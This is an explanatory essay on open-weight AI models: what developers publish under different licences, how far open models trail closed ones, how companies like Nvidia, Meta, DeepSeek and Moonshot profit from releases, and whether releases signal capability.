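# Why AI developers release frontier models openly, and whether openness delivers transparency

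## What is released when a frontier AI model is called open?

Companies that train large AI models mostly keep them private and sell access. Customers of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI reach the companies' strongest models through an app or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. Other developers put models online for anyone to download, and people call these models "open". Some of them cost large sums to train and come close to the frontier, the highest general capability available at the time. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about why developers publish such expensive models and how much the public learns from their release.

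AI developers once routinely published their models. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* traces the practice to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and the move away from it to GPT-2, which OpenAI held back for nine months in 2019. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, now tracks 96 models and counts 51% of them as open "in some fashion". That phrase covers everything from a file of model weights under a license with revenue limits to the complete record of how a developer built the model.

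### How a developer makes a model, and what it can publish

The work starts with data: web pages, books, computer code and other material, which the developer collects, filters and mixes. Engineers then write code to prepare that data, to define the model's architecture (the arrangement of its mathematical operations) and to run the training. During the training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the code adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true continuation more probable. Those numbers are the weights. In symbols, the code searches for weights $\theta$ that make this quantity small:

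$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_T$ is the training text, split into words or pieces of words, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to each next piece.

Anyone who has the weights $\theta$ and the architecture can compute $p_\theta$, which means they can run the model. The training text $x$ is not needed after training. So a person who has only the weights can use and alter the model, but has no list of what it learned from.

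After the main training run, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen material, such as example conversations, ratings of answers, or problems with checkable solutions. Fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant, and developers also use it to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. They can publish or withhold the fine-tuning data and code separately from those of the main run.

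| Part | Closed, with an API | Weights, restrictive licence | Weights, permissive licence | Everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers from the finished model | Yes, for as long as the developer offers them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights, and the code to run them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right to modify and resell | No, apart from any fine-tuning service the developer sells | With conditions | Yes | Yes |
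| Code for preparing data and training | No | Usually no | Usually no | Yes |
| Training data, or a detailed account of it | No | Usually no | Usually no, sometimes in part | Yes |
| Snapshots of the weights during training | No | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| Examples | Claude, GPT | Kimi K3, MiniMax M3 | GLM-5.2, gpt-oss | Olmo, Pythia |

The two middle columns differ only in the contract. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both borrowed from software, let anyone use, change, sell and pass on the model as long as they keep the licence notice. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, lists the conditions that developers add when they write their own terms. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to the model once they pass $20 million in revenue. Meta required products that used Llama 4 to display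 the words "Built with Llama". Google's terms for its early Gemma models let the company restrict use remotely. Courts have tested very little of these licences. RedMonk also doubts their legal basis, because it is not settled in law that copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, a licence that rests on copyright may be unenforceable.

Licence terms also vary between models from the same company. Alibaba released the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8 under the permissive Apache licence, and the 2.4-trillion-weight version under a licence that restricts commercial use. But Hugging Face, the site where most developers post their models, found in the summer of 2026 that more than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion weights still had fairly permissive licences (钛媒体, 2026, *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*).

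### Where "open source" begins

The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open source software since 1998, does not consider a model open source just because its weights have a permissive licence. In 2024 it published the Open Source AI Definition to extend four freedoms from software to AI: to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. The Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) lists what a developer must publish to meet the definition: the weights, the training code, and the training data or, failing that, a thorough description of how the developer put the data together.

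The most contestable part of the definition is that it lets a developer describe the training data instead of releasing it. The description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, so the developer must state where the material came from, how it was selected and filtered, and where others can get the parts that are public or for sale. The definition allows this because a model may have learned from medical records or copyrighted books that its developer has no right to republish, and a stricter rule would exclude such models however candid the developer was. But an outsider with only a description cannot search the data for a particular document or repeat the training exactly.

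Some research needs the training data itself. The Open Source Initiative gives the example of Olmo, a language model from the non-profit institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised and later forgot it. They had the full training set and snapshots of the weights from different stages of training. A written description of the data would probably not have been enough, because they had to know that the added facts were new to the model.

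Hardly any prominent release gets as far as the prose account. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe. (The ten criteria that Mozilla prints beside this result belong to the older software definition, which has nothing on training data. The requirement comes from the 2024 one.)

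A yes-or-no definition puts nearly all of these releases in the same category, though they differ considerably. In a 2023 paper, Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, proposed treating release as a gradient, running from fully closed systems through staged release, hosted access, APIs and downloadable models to fully open ones. Lambert cites the paper and calls Nvidia's Nemotron models the best example of a middle case, since Nvidia publishes a good amount of the training data but not all of it. Releases also differ in timing. According to RedMonk, Chinese developers usually post the weights 10 to 14 days after a model appears, while American developers have often taken a hundred days or more, when they posted them at all.

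The gradient describes releases better, and the definition is more useful for deciding who may use a label. Below, "open-weight" means that anyone can download the weights, whatever else the developer withholds. "Open source" refers only to models released with weights, code, and either the data or a detailed account of it, under terms that allow use, study, change and sharing.

### Who publishes what in late 2026

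Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The main developers are Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai/Zhipu (GLM), MiniMax and Xiaomi (MiMo). *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (华尔街见闻, 2026) reports Hugging Face's figures for the first seven months of the year. The largest Chinese release of each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. Original American models reached 130 billion weights in only two of those months, and they came from Nvidia and the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Most of the other American releases above 100 billion were adaptations of Chinese models.

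Western developers became more active in the autumn. Thinking Machines, Nvidia, Meta, Reflection and the French company Mistral all released open-weight models that drew attention, and Amazon published the weights of a large model called Ergo on 1 December. Google, IBM and OpenAI offer smaller open-weight models. Meta and OpenAI have each switched between open and closed releases more than once.

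Far fewer developers also publish their data and code, and few of them sell models. Lambert, who helped build Olmo, names Ai2, the research group EleutherAI (Pythia), Hugging Face (SmolLM) and the Marin project. Mozilla adds a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

### How far the open-weight models trail

The gap on general tests at the end of 2026 is roughly three or four months, though careful estimates range from two to six months and are higher for some kinds of work.

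*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, has the newest estimate of how far open-weight models lag closed ones. It uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Fall 2026* (Hugging Face, 2026), a survey published three days before Raschka's post, puts the lag at two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months, based on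 the length of the tasks that models can finish.

Some of the disagreement is about how to measure the lag. Raschka measures from the first day a publicly available closed model matched the open-weight model's score. Epoch AI measures from the most recent day the best closed model was not significantly better. Suppose a closed model scores 100 on 1 January, no model beats it until 1 June, and an open-weight model scores 100 on 1 July. The open-weight model is six months behind by Raschka's rule and one month behind by Epoch AI's. Epoch AI also allows for statistical noise, so a near-tie counts as catching up. If it required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, its estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six.

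The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the 93-day figure is for the same model a month later.

A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a June snapshot of another Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months before, but the leading closed model already scored 60. When a closed developer makes a big jump, the gap in points widens at once, but the gap in months, counted this way, grows only as time passes. By 1 September, after Moonshot had released Kimi K3, Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index. On Epoch AI's index the difference was five points, down from an average of eight for January to May.

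The measured gap between open-weight and closed models probably depends most on the choice of test. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leader, according to Hugging Face figures reported by 凤凰网. In the same report, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% on a test of scientific work and most other open-weight models scored below 10%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 63%. A reader told that open models lag by "two to five months" would not expect so large a gap. The gap in security work falls in between. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months with GLM-5.2. Its estimate is a range because the model did relatively better on narrow tasks than on long simulated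 attacks.

Public tests may also understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions anyone can read and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI sees the same tendency and suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to the public tests. It adds that the leading closed companies do not always release their best models, so outsiders cannot include those models in the comparison. Both effects make the real gap larger than the published one, though it is hard to say by how much.

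It is less clear than headlines suggest whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap moves in cycles: a closed laboratory finds a new method and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. They also find that the time open-weight models take to catch up has halved with each new era of the technology, but they count only three eras, which is limited evidence for a trend.

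### Two separate questions

A company that publishes its model's weights gives competitors and customers a product a few months behind the best they could buy. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," according to RedMonk. Yet a year later Amazon was giving Ergo away. What a developer gains from a release can differ from what the public gains. For example, a chip maker can withhold the training data without losing the hardware orders its free model brings in, but a researcher needs that data to know what the model learned from.

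## How can a company profit from giving a model away?

Several of the companies that release models that are expensive to develop earn their money from another product, and a free model can increase sales of that product. Economists call two goods complements when a lower price for one makes people buy more of the other. Cheaper printers, for example, increase sales of ink. Models and computing are complements because running a model requires chips, so a company that sells computing would like models to be cheap.

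### Selling the computing

Suppose a customer spends $100 a month on AI, of which $60 goes to the developer of a closed model and $40 goes to a cloud company for the computers that run the customer's own software. Then another developer releases a comparable model for free. The customer downloads it, spends $35 of the $60 on the computing needed to run it, and keeps the remaining $25.

| | Before | After | Change |
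| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed developer's revenue | $60 | $0 | −$60 |
| Computing seller's revenue from the customer | $40 | $75 | +$35 |
| Money the customer keeps | $0 | $25 | +$25 |

The closed developer loses exactly what the other two gain. The table does not include the developer of the free model, which has paid for the training and earned nothing, unless it is also the computing seller.

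This example overstates the computing seller's gain, because closed developers buy computing too. Suppose the closed developer spent $25 of its $60 on chips to answer this customer's requests, and bought them from the same company. That company took in $65 before the release and $75 after it, so it gained $10, not $35. If the customer had moved only $20 to computing, the company would have lost $5. A chip maker that sells to everyone therefore gains only if customers spend more on running the free model than the closed developer spent on running its own.

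Nvidia is the clearest case of a company in this position. In November 2026, it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia* (2026) argues that Nvidia is perhaps the only company that can afford to give its models away, since it earns the money back on hardware. The article covers a keynote in which Jensen Huang, then chief executive, presented open models for particular industries, including healthcare, financial services and telecommunications. A hospital group that would never train its own model might still buy chips to run one.

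Nvidia also has a defensive reason to release open models. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that Chinese developers increasingly tune their open-weight models for other companies' chips, and that DeepSeek had reportedly trained an upcoming model entirely on Huawei chips. Developers who build on those models have less reason to buy from Nvidia. Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia released with its training data and recipes, gives them an alternative that runs best on Nvidia hardware. According to The Decoder, however, it scored below a Qwen model of comparable size when it came out.

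By building models, Nvidia also learns what its chips should do. Nvidia's *Open Secret* gives the example of NVFP4, a number format that stores each weight in four bits during training and uses much less energy. Nvidia discovered it while working on Nemotron, and it now influences the design of the company's future systems. But Nvidia would have learned this even if it had not released Nemotron.

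I don't think anyone outside Nvidia can tell how many chips Nemotron sells.

Its data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, but the makers of closed models also buy its chips, so it is hard to tell from the total how much the free models add.

Cloud companies are less certain to capture the extra spending, because a customer can run a free model on any cloud. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) describes how Amazon sells computing around other companies' open models, including DeepSeek's and Meta's, and integrates those models closely with its other services. Amazon gained from those releases without paying for the training. Alibaba, which runs China's leading cloud business, has hedged against this. It gives smaller Qwen models away on permissive terms, but the newsletter Interconnected reported in July 2026 that Alibaba had also tried offering the most advanced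 version only on its own cloud.

### What Meta told investors in 2024

Meta sells neither chips nor cloud computing. In 2023 its apps brought in $133.0 billion, including $131.9 billion from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, knew that investors wondered why such a company would give away its Llama models, and he answered them on 1 February 2024 in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024).

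Zuckerberg said that outsiders make open source software safer and cheaper to run by scrutinizing and developing it. He added that such software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier for Meta to bring other people's innovations into its products. Openness also helped Meta recruit. He thought the company gave up little because other open models would exist anyway and Meta's real advantages were its data and products.

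Giving models away helps Meta's advertising business indirectly. Meta runs the models inside its own apps, so it benefits when they get better or cheaper to run. Zuckerberg expected Meta to own computing power equal to about 600,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024. If outsiders' work let Meta do the same job with 5% less computing power, it would save the equivalent of 30,000 chips. Foster contrasts Meta, which uses its models as a tool, with OpenAI, whose business is the leading model itself.

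Zuckerberg expected the policy to remain right for Meta, but the company has since changed it more than once. He also based his reasoning on open source software, which differs from models in ways that matter for both standards and outside improvements.

### Becoming the standard

A company profits from owning a standard when its users find it hard to switch to another. Foster takes an example from earlier work by Widder and colleagues. Google gave away TensorFlow, a software library for building AI systems, and designed it to run easily on the specialised chips in its cloud. Programmers who learned TensorFlow wrote programs that suited Google's hardware, so moving elsewhere later took extra work.

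Models are easier to swap. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* explains how to run the model behind an interface compatible with OpenAI's. A program written for a GPT model can then send its requests to Kimi with small changes, though the program's owner may have to rework the prompts. The standard here is the interface, which came from OpenAI, a company that keeps its best models closed.

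Popularity among developers hasn't lasted either. Zuckerberg hoped in 2024 that companies would standardise on Meta's models, but by 2026 many of the large American releases were adaptations of Chinese models. A lead in open models may still help a company while it lasts, because engineers tune their software for popular models.

### Improvements from outside

Outsiders rarely improve the released model itself. Ye and Zhou (2026), in *From OSS to Open Source AI*, compared 1.44 million model repositories on Hugging Face with a similar number of software projects on GitHub. Among the people who changed files in organisations' model repositories, 79.55% belonged to the organisation and 19.36% worked for Hugging Face. That leaves 1.09% from outside. An earlier study that they cite found that outsiders made 56.7% of the changes to company-owned software projects. (One figure counts people and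 the other counts changes, but the difference is too large for that to explain.)

The discussions differ too. On GitHub, 42.7% were bug reports and 28.2% were suggestions. On Hugging Face, the largest group, 40.0%, were requests for help using the model. Ye and Zhou's interviewees attributed this to the fact that nobody can review weights line by line, as they would code, and to the cost of the computing needed to test a change.

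These counts leave out some valuable work done elsewhere. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how outside engineers ran DeepSeek's model on 96 Nvidia chips with open source software and nearly matched the speed DeepSeek had reported for its own system. In 2026, DeepSeek V4 ran badly on AMD's chips at first, but AMD's engineers made it run more than 100 times faster on them within 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis.

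The developer also benefits from competitors' research. Nvidia used Qwen and DeepSeek R1 to improve the data for Nemotron, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses a technique from researchers at Nvidia and MIT. So Zuckerberg was partly right about outside improvements, but the developer has to share them with everybody else. LMSYS's engineers made DeepSeek's model more useful, but they also showed other companies how to undercut DeepSeek. LMSYS put the cost of its setup at $0.20 per million output tokens (pieces of words), about a fifth of what DeepSeek's own API charged.

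### Selling access to a model anyone can copy

DeepSeek releases its models under the MIT licence, so companies can run them on their own computers without paying DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* draws on leaked minutes of a 2026 meeting where chief executive Liang Wenfeng told investors that business customers were DeepSeek's largest source of revenue. ChinaTalk infers that these customers must be paying for the API.

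They pay because efficient serving takes scale. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models divide much of their work among "experts", smaller networks inside the model. Each layer has 256 of them, and each token passes through only eight. If a system processes $B$ tokens at once, the average expert receives

$$B \times \frac{8}{256} = \frac{B}{32}$$

tokens. With 32 requests under way, each producing one token at a time, that is a single token per expert, and the chips spend much of their time fetching weights for very little work. A busy API combines requests from thousands of customers. DeepSeek spread the stage that writes the answers across groups of 18 machines with 144 chips in total, which few customers could keep busy by themselves.

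The best-known figures for this business come from DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a post from early 2025 about 24 hours of traffic. They are a daily revenue of $562,027 and a profit margin of 545%, and both are theoretical. DeepSeek calculated what it would have earned if it had billed every token at R1's prices:

| Tokens in 24 hours | Price per million | Revenue if all were billed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 342 billion input tokens already in storage | $0.14 | $47,880 |
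| 266 billion other input tokens | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| 168 billion output tokens | $2.19 | $367,920 |

The rounded token counts give about $562,100. For the cost, DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each chip. An average of 226.75 machines with eight chips each comes to $87,072 a day, and the margin is the profit divided by that cost:

$$\frac{562{,}027 - 87{,}072}{87{,}072} \approx 545\%$$

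As a share of revenue, the more usual way to state a margin, it would be about 85%.

DeepSeek wrote that its actual revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical $562,027 because V3 was priced below R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. Eduardo Baptista reported this caveat for Reuters at the time, but ChinaTalk later presented the figure as money that the API had earned. The cost figure covers chip rental but leaves out training, research and salaries. Still, DeepSeek needed to collect only about 15% of the theoretical revenue to pay for the chips that served its users. The post is therefore good evidence that serving an open-weight model can be cheap, though it doesn't establish how much DeepSeek earned.

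Newer evidence is more favourable, though less exact. Liang apparently gave investors a hypothetical figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for business revenue in 2026. The investment-research site Sacra reports that DeepSeek raised its prices by 2.3 to 4.5 times in late summer 2026 and that demand held. If customers saw all hosts of the same weights as interchangeable, a rise of that size should have driven many of them away.

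According to the website BestHub, Volcano Engine and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Baidu undercut the developers of open models by selling cheap coding subscriptions built on those models. MiniMax then tightened its licence but kept personal, academic and self-hosted coding use free.

### Licences that charge resellers

Moonshot tries to recover some of the money that other hosts make from Kimi K3 by requiring larger resellers to sign a separate agreement. The requirement applies to businesses that sell "Model as a Service", meaning access that lets outsiders run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. The $20 million threshold applies to the total revenue of the business and its affiliates over any 12 consecutive months, however little of it comes from K3.

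Some invented users show where the lines fall:

| User | Main condition |
| --- | --- |
| A bank that runs K3 only for its own staff | None beyond keeping the licence notice |
| A small host that sells K3 access, with group revenue of $5 million a year | None beyond keeping the licence notice |
| A cloud company that sells K3 access, with group revenue of $30 million a year | A separate agreement with Moonshot |
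| A coding app with K3 built in and revenue of $25 million a month | Show the name "Kimi K3" to users |

The last condition also applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users. Customers who use K3 through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners are exempt from both requirements.

Some earlier licences set limits that only very large companies would reach. Foster lists Llama as free for companies with fewer than 700 million users and Qwen1.5 for those with fewer than 100 million. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot's own licence for Kimi K2, in July 2025, asked big commercial users only to display the model's name. K3's limit is far lower, and Interconnected expects almost every cloud platform that resells models to exceed it.

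The licence specifies no fee or percentage. Interconnected says Moonshot will probably get a share of the hosts' revenue, which is a reasonable guess. Prices at launch are consistent with it. Willison found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. But K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so hosts may have found it too expensive to serve for less.

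Charging hosts creates a legal risk. An American cloud company could download earlier Kimi models and sell access without dealing with Moonshot. Now it needs a contract with Moonshot, a Chinese company, and Interconnected argues that the US government could block a contract much more easily than a download.

### When the model is the only product

A community manager, one of ten people Ye and Zhou interviewed, doubted that start-ups would release their models at all. Big companies have other services to sell, the manager said, but "for small companies, the model itself is all they have." That prediction was wrong, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other young companies release their strongest models, but the concern about how such companies will make money is harder to dismiss.

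Moonshot's experience suggests that a closed model earns little if nobody has heard of it. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so few users that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. The reputation it gained brought paying customers. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) puts the company's annualised revenue above $100 million in early March, a month after it released Kimi K2.5. K2.5 was also a better model than its predecessors, so openness can't explain all of that revenue.

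According to the same report, some business customers offered Moonshot commitments and prepaid guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars for priority access to its computers, even though they could have downloaded K2.5 for free. They wanted computing capacity, and Moonshot was short of it. When K3 came out in July, the company had to pause new sign-ups. A developer in that position loses little when another host serves customers it would have turned away, and with a licence like K3's it may earn something from them.

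Liang told investors that more capable models can quickly make competitors' products obsolete, so DeepSeek puts most of its resources into research and little into its existing products. That strategy needs funding that can wait for returns, and DeepSeek has had the backing of Liang's wealthy hedge fund. Even so, Liang said the company might soon make a net profit.

The caution is due to the large sums at stake. Another of Ye and Zhou's interviewees said their company had invested more than $500 million in a year, 70% of it in computing. Moonshot's annualised revenue in March would have covered less than a third of what that company spent on computing.

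## Does an open release prove that a developer is capable?

A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on models before it earns much has to persuade investors, customers and recruits that it is good at making them. Every developer claims to be, so the claim alone is weak evidence. Publishing the weights lets outsiders test the model themselves, which gives them strong evidence of how good it is but much weaker evidence of what it cost, what data it was trained on, or whether the developer could make a better one.

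Economists have two theories of how a firm can convince people of its quality when they cannot see it for themselves. The firm can sacrifice something, or it can provide evidence that outsiders can check.

### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained how a degree could raise a worker's pay even if studying added nothing to their skills. This works only if studying is harder for less able people. Suppose a degree adds $100,000 to lifetime pay, and the effort of earning it feels like a loss of $60,000 to an able worker and $150,000 to a less able one. Only the able worker enrols, so employers are right to pay graduates more.

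For a developer, let $B$ be what it gains when outsiders believe it is strong, and let $C$ be what it loses by releasing its model. Only strong developers release their models if

$$C_{\text{strong}} < B < C_{\text{weak}}$$

A developer that releases its model openly gives up the profit it could have made by keeping the model closed. A strong developer seems to lose more this way than a weak one, because a better model would have earned more. If outsiders could see only this sacrifice and had no way to test the model, a release would not be evidence of capability, because weak developers would have less to lose by releasing.

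An open release might still signal capability if stronger developers can replace their models sooner. A developer that releases a model gives up exclusive income from it only until its own next model makes that one obsolete. Suppose two developers each earn $10 million a month from exclusive control of a model. One will have a successor ready in three months and the other in twelve, so release costs the first $30 million and the second $120 million. If a reputation for strength is worth $60 million, only the faster developer releases. Outsiders could then infer from the release that a better model is coming, which they can't learn by running the current one.

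But this assumes that both models earn the same. If the faster developer's model is good enough to earn $50 million a month, that developer loses $150 million, more than the slower one. Liang Wenfeng told investors that new models quickly make products obsolete, which suggests that DeepSeek expects to lose little by giving a model away. It is unclear whether that holds for a company with a larger lead.

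### Verifiable disclosure

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out the other theory in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume that the hidden data are very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

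Suppose that developers' models range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and each developer knows the quality of its own model. If no developer discloses its model's quality, buyers assume the average, 50. Every developer above 50 then gains by proving its model's quality. Buyers now assume that the remaining models average 25, so developers above 25 prove theirs too, and so on until only the very worst has nothing to gain. As Harbaugh and To (2005) describe, a firm therefore has to disclose mediocre and even bad news, or people will suspect worse.

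The process stops early if disclosure is expensive. Let it cost the equivalent of $c$ points of quality, and let $t$ be the quality at which a developer is indifferent. The silent developers, who lie between 0 and $t$, average $t/2$, so

$$t - c = \frac{t}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = 2c$$

With a cost of 20 points, every developer below 40 stays silent and buyers value the silent ones at 20.

Downloadable weights fit this theory better than Spence's. A weak developer can't bluff because people will run its model and publish the scores, which they would do even if the release cost the developer nothing. That leaves Spence's theory to explain why a developer would give the weights away when it could have proved the same quality at lower cost.

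### Why leading developers can stay closed

Customers can test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through an API, so few people conclude that these developers are hiding something by withholding their weights, even though the disclosure theory, taken literally, implies it. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's model to employers who can also observe ability directly, though imperfectly, much as customers can with an API.

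Outsiders could measure the capability of Meta's Muse Spark without its weights. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta kept the model closed and did not disclose its number of weights, architecture or training data. Artificial Analysis still gave it 52 points, fourth place on its index, and found that it used about 59 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 158 million for Claude Opus 4.6. A customer choosing between the two models would have learned little more about their quality from the weights.

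The leading developer also has the most to lose from an open release. Competitors can already nearly match the model of a company that is several months behind, but the leader would give up some of its lead to demonstrate a capability it had already shown through an API.

The theory also assumes that buyers know the seller has something to disclose. They often don't, because closed companies keep some models private. Outsiders who don't know that a model exists can't think less of its developer for saying nothing about it.

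Similar patterns appear in other industries. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research in which top business schools were the least likely to publicise their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. The highest-rated restaurants likewise did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while those rated slightly lower used theirs to stand out. Harbaugh and To suggest this happens because those already highly regarded can look too eager if they announce good news that mediocre ones could also announce. They tested this by looking at which academics used "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabuses.

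AI appears to be divided in much the same way, with the leaders mostly closed and the challengers mostly open. But releasing a model's weights, unlike displaying a restaurant's hygiene rating, gives rivals something they can use. The resulting commercial loss is probably enough to explain why the leading AI companies withhold their weights, even if they aren't worried about looking eager.

### What outsiders can check

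| Claim about a model | With API access | With the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on a test | Yes, for whatever version the developer serves that day | Yes, for a fixed version that anyone can test again |
| Its size and architecture | No | Yes |
| What it costs to run | Only the price and the speed | Yes, on the tester's own chips |
| What it cost to train | No | Only whether the figure is plausible |
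| What data it learned from | Hints at most | More hints, but no list |
| Whether the developer used distillation | Hints at most | More hints, but rarely proof |

Downloaded weights are better than an API for testing mainly because the model stays the same. A developer can alter the model behind an API, or run several copies of it on a hard question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, Artificial Analysis measured Muse Spark at 39.9%, while Meta reported 58%. Both figures may be accurate, since Meta used a mode that launches several agents and combines their answers. With downloaded weights, the tester decides how to run the model, and another laboratory can repeat the test on the same file years later.

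Outsiders can also measure what a model costs to run, as LMSYS did with DeepSeek's model. The result can help customers judge whether a low API price will last.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is harder to establish. Two models may give similar answers because one was distilled from the other, or because both were trained on the same web pages, some of which now contain AI-written text. If a company depended on a rival's outputs, a good score still shows that it made a useful model, but the company may be unable to make the next advance by itself.

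In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) points out that if the accusations against open-weight developers are right, closed companies have paid for much of the work. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, adds that some people doubt the recent accusations because of the timeline and the limits of the technique, while others find support for them.

### DeepSeek R1

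DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a technical report. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the mathematics and coding tests in the report, it came close to OpenAI's closed model o1. Anyone could try it free in an app, and API customers paid less than 4% of o1's price for output tokens. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and it lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for an American company up to that time.

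The open weights only partly explain how investors reacted to DeepSeek. Investors learned of the free app, the low price and a surprisingly small training cost at about the same time, and very few of them can have run the model. The weights probably contributed indirectly, because engineers around the world could test DeepSeek's performance claims within days and share their results.

They could not test the training cost so easily. DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model further, and its technical report for V3 gave a figure for the earlier model's training:

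$$2.788 \text{ million chip-hours} \times \$2 \text{ per hour} = \$5.576 \text{ million}$$

The V3 report said that its training cost figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the cost of building a rival to ChatGPT. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips. The two figures are compatible because the V3 figure is the notional rent for one successful training run, while the SemiAnalysis figure is the price of hardware that DeepSeek used for all its work.

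The weights do allow a rough check on the smaller figure. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight that the model uses on that token. Anyone can confirm from the published files that V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. DeepSeek said that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

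operations. Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, or roughly a third of the chip's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Large training runs often achieve something like that, so the claim is plausible.

But DeepSeek reported the number of training tokens itself, and the released weights can't confirm it. Training on twice as many tokens would have cost about twice as much and produced a file of exactly the same size. The file also can't show whether DeepSeek used distillation, though OpenAI said within days that it had seen evidence of it.

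Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed developers at Hugging Face and the Chinese company Ant Group whose teams had tried to recreate R1's abilities by reproducing DeepSeek's method. The Ant Group developer wanted to share datasets and training frameworks openly because DeepSeek had published neither. A successful reproduction is better evidence that a method works than the finished weights are, but it doesn't establish what the original developer spent.

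### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models. It promoted the larger one, Maverick, with a score that would have placed it second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. LMArena ranked the version people could download 32nd.

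Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so it behaved rather like Milgrom's salesman, who picks the most flattering data without misreporting them. A sceptical reader would have asked for the downloadable model's score, and testers could find it without Meta's help because the weights were public. A leaderboard rank is good evidence only if the ranked model is the one the developer publishes, and after Llama 4 it became natural to check this.

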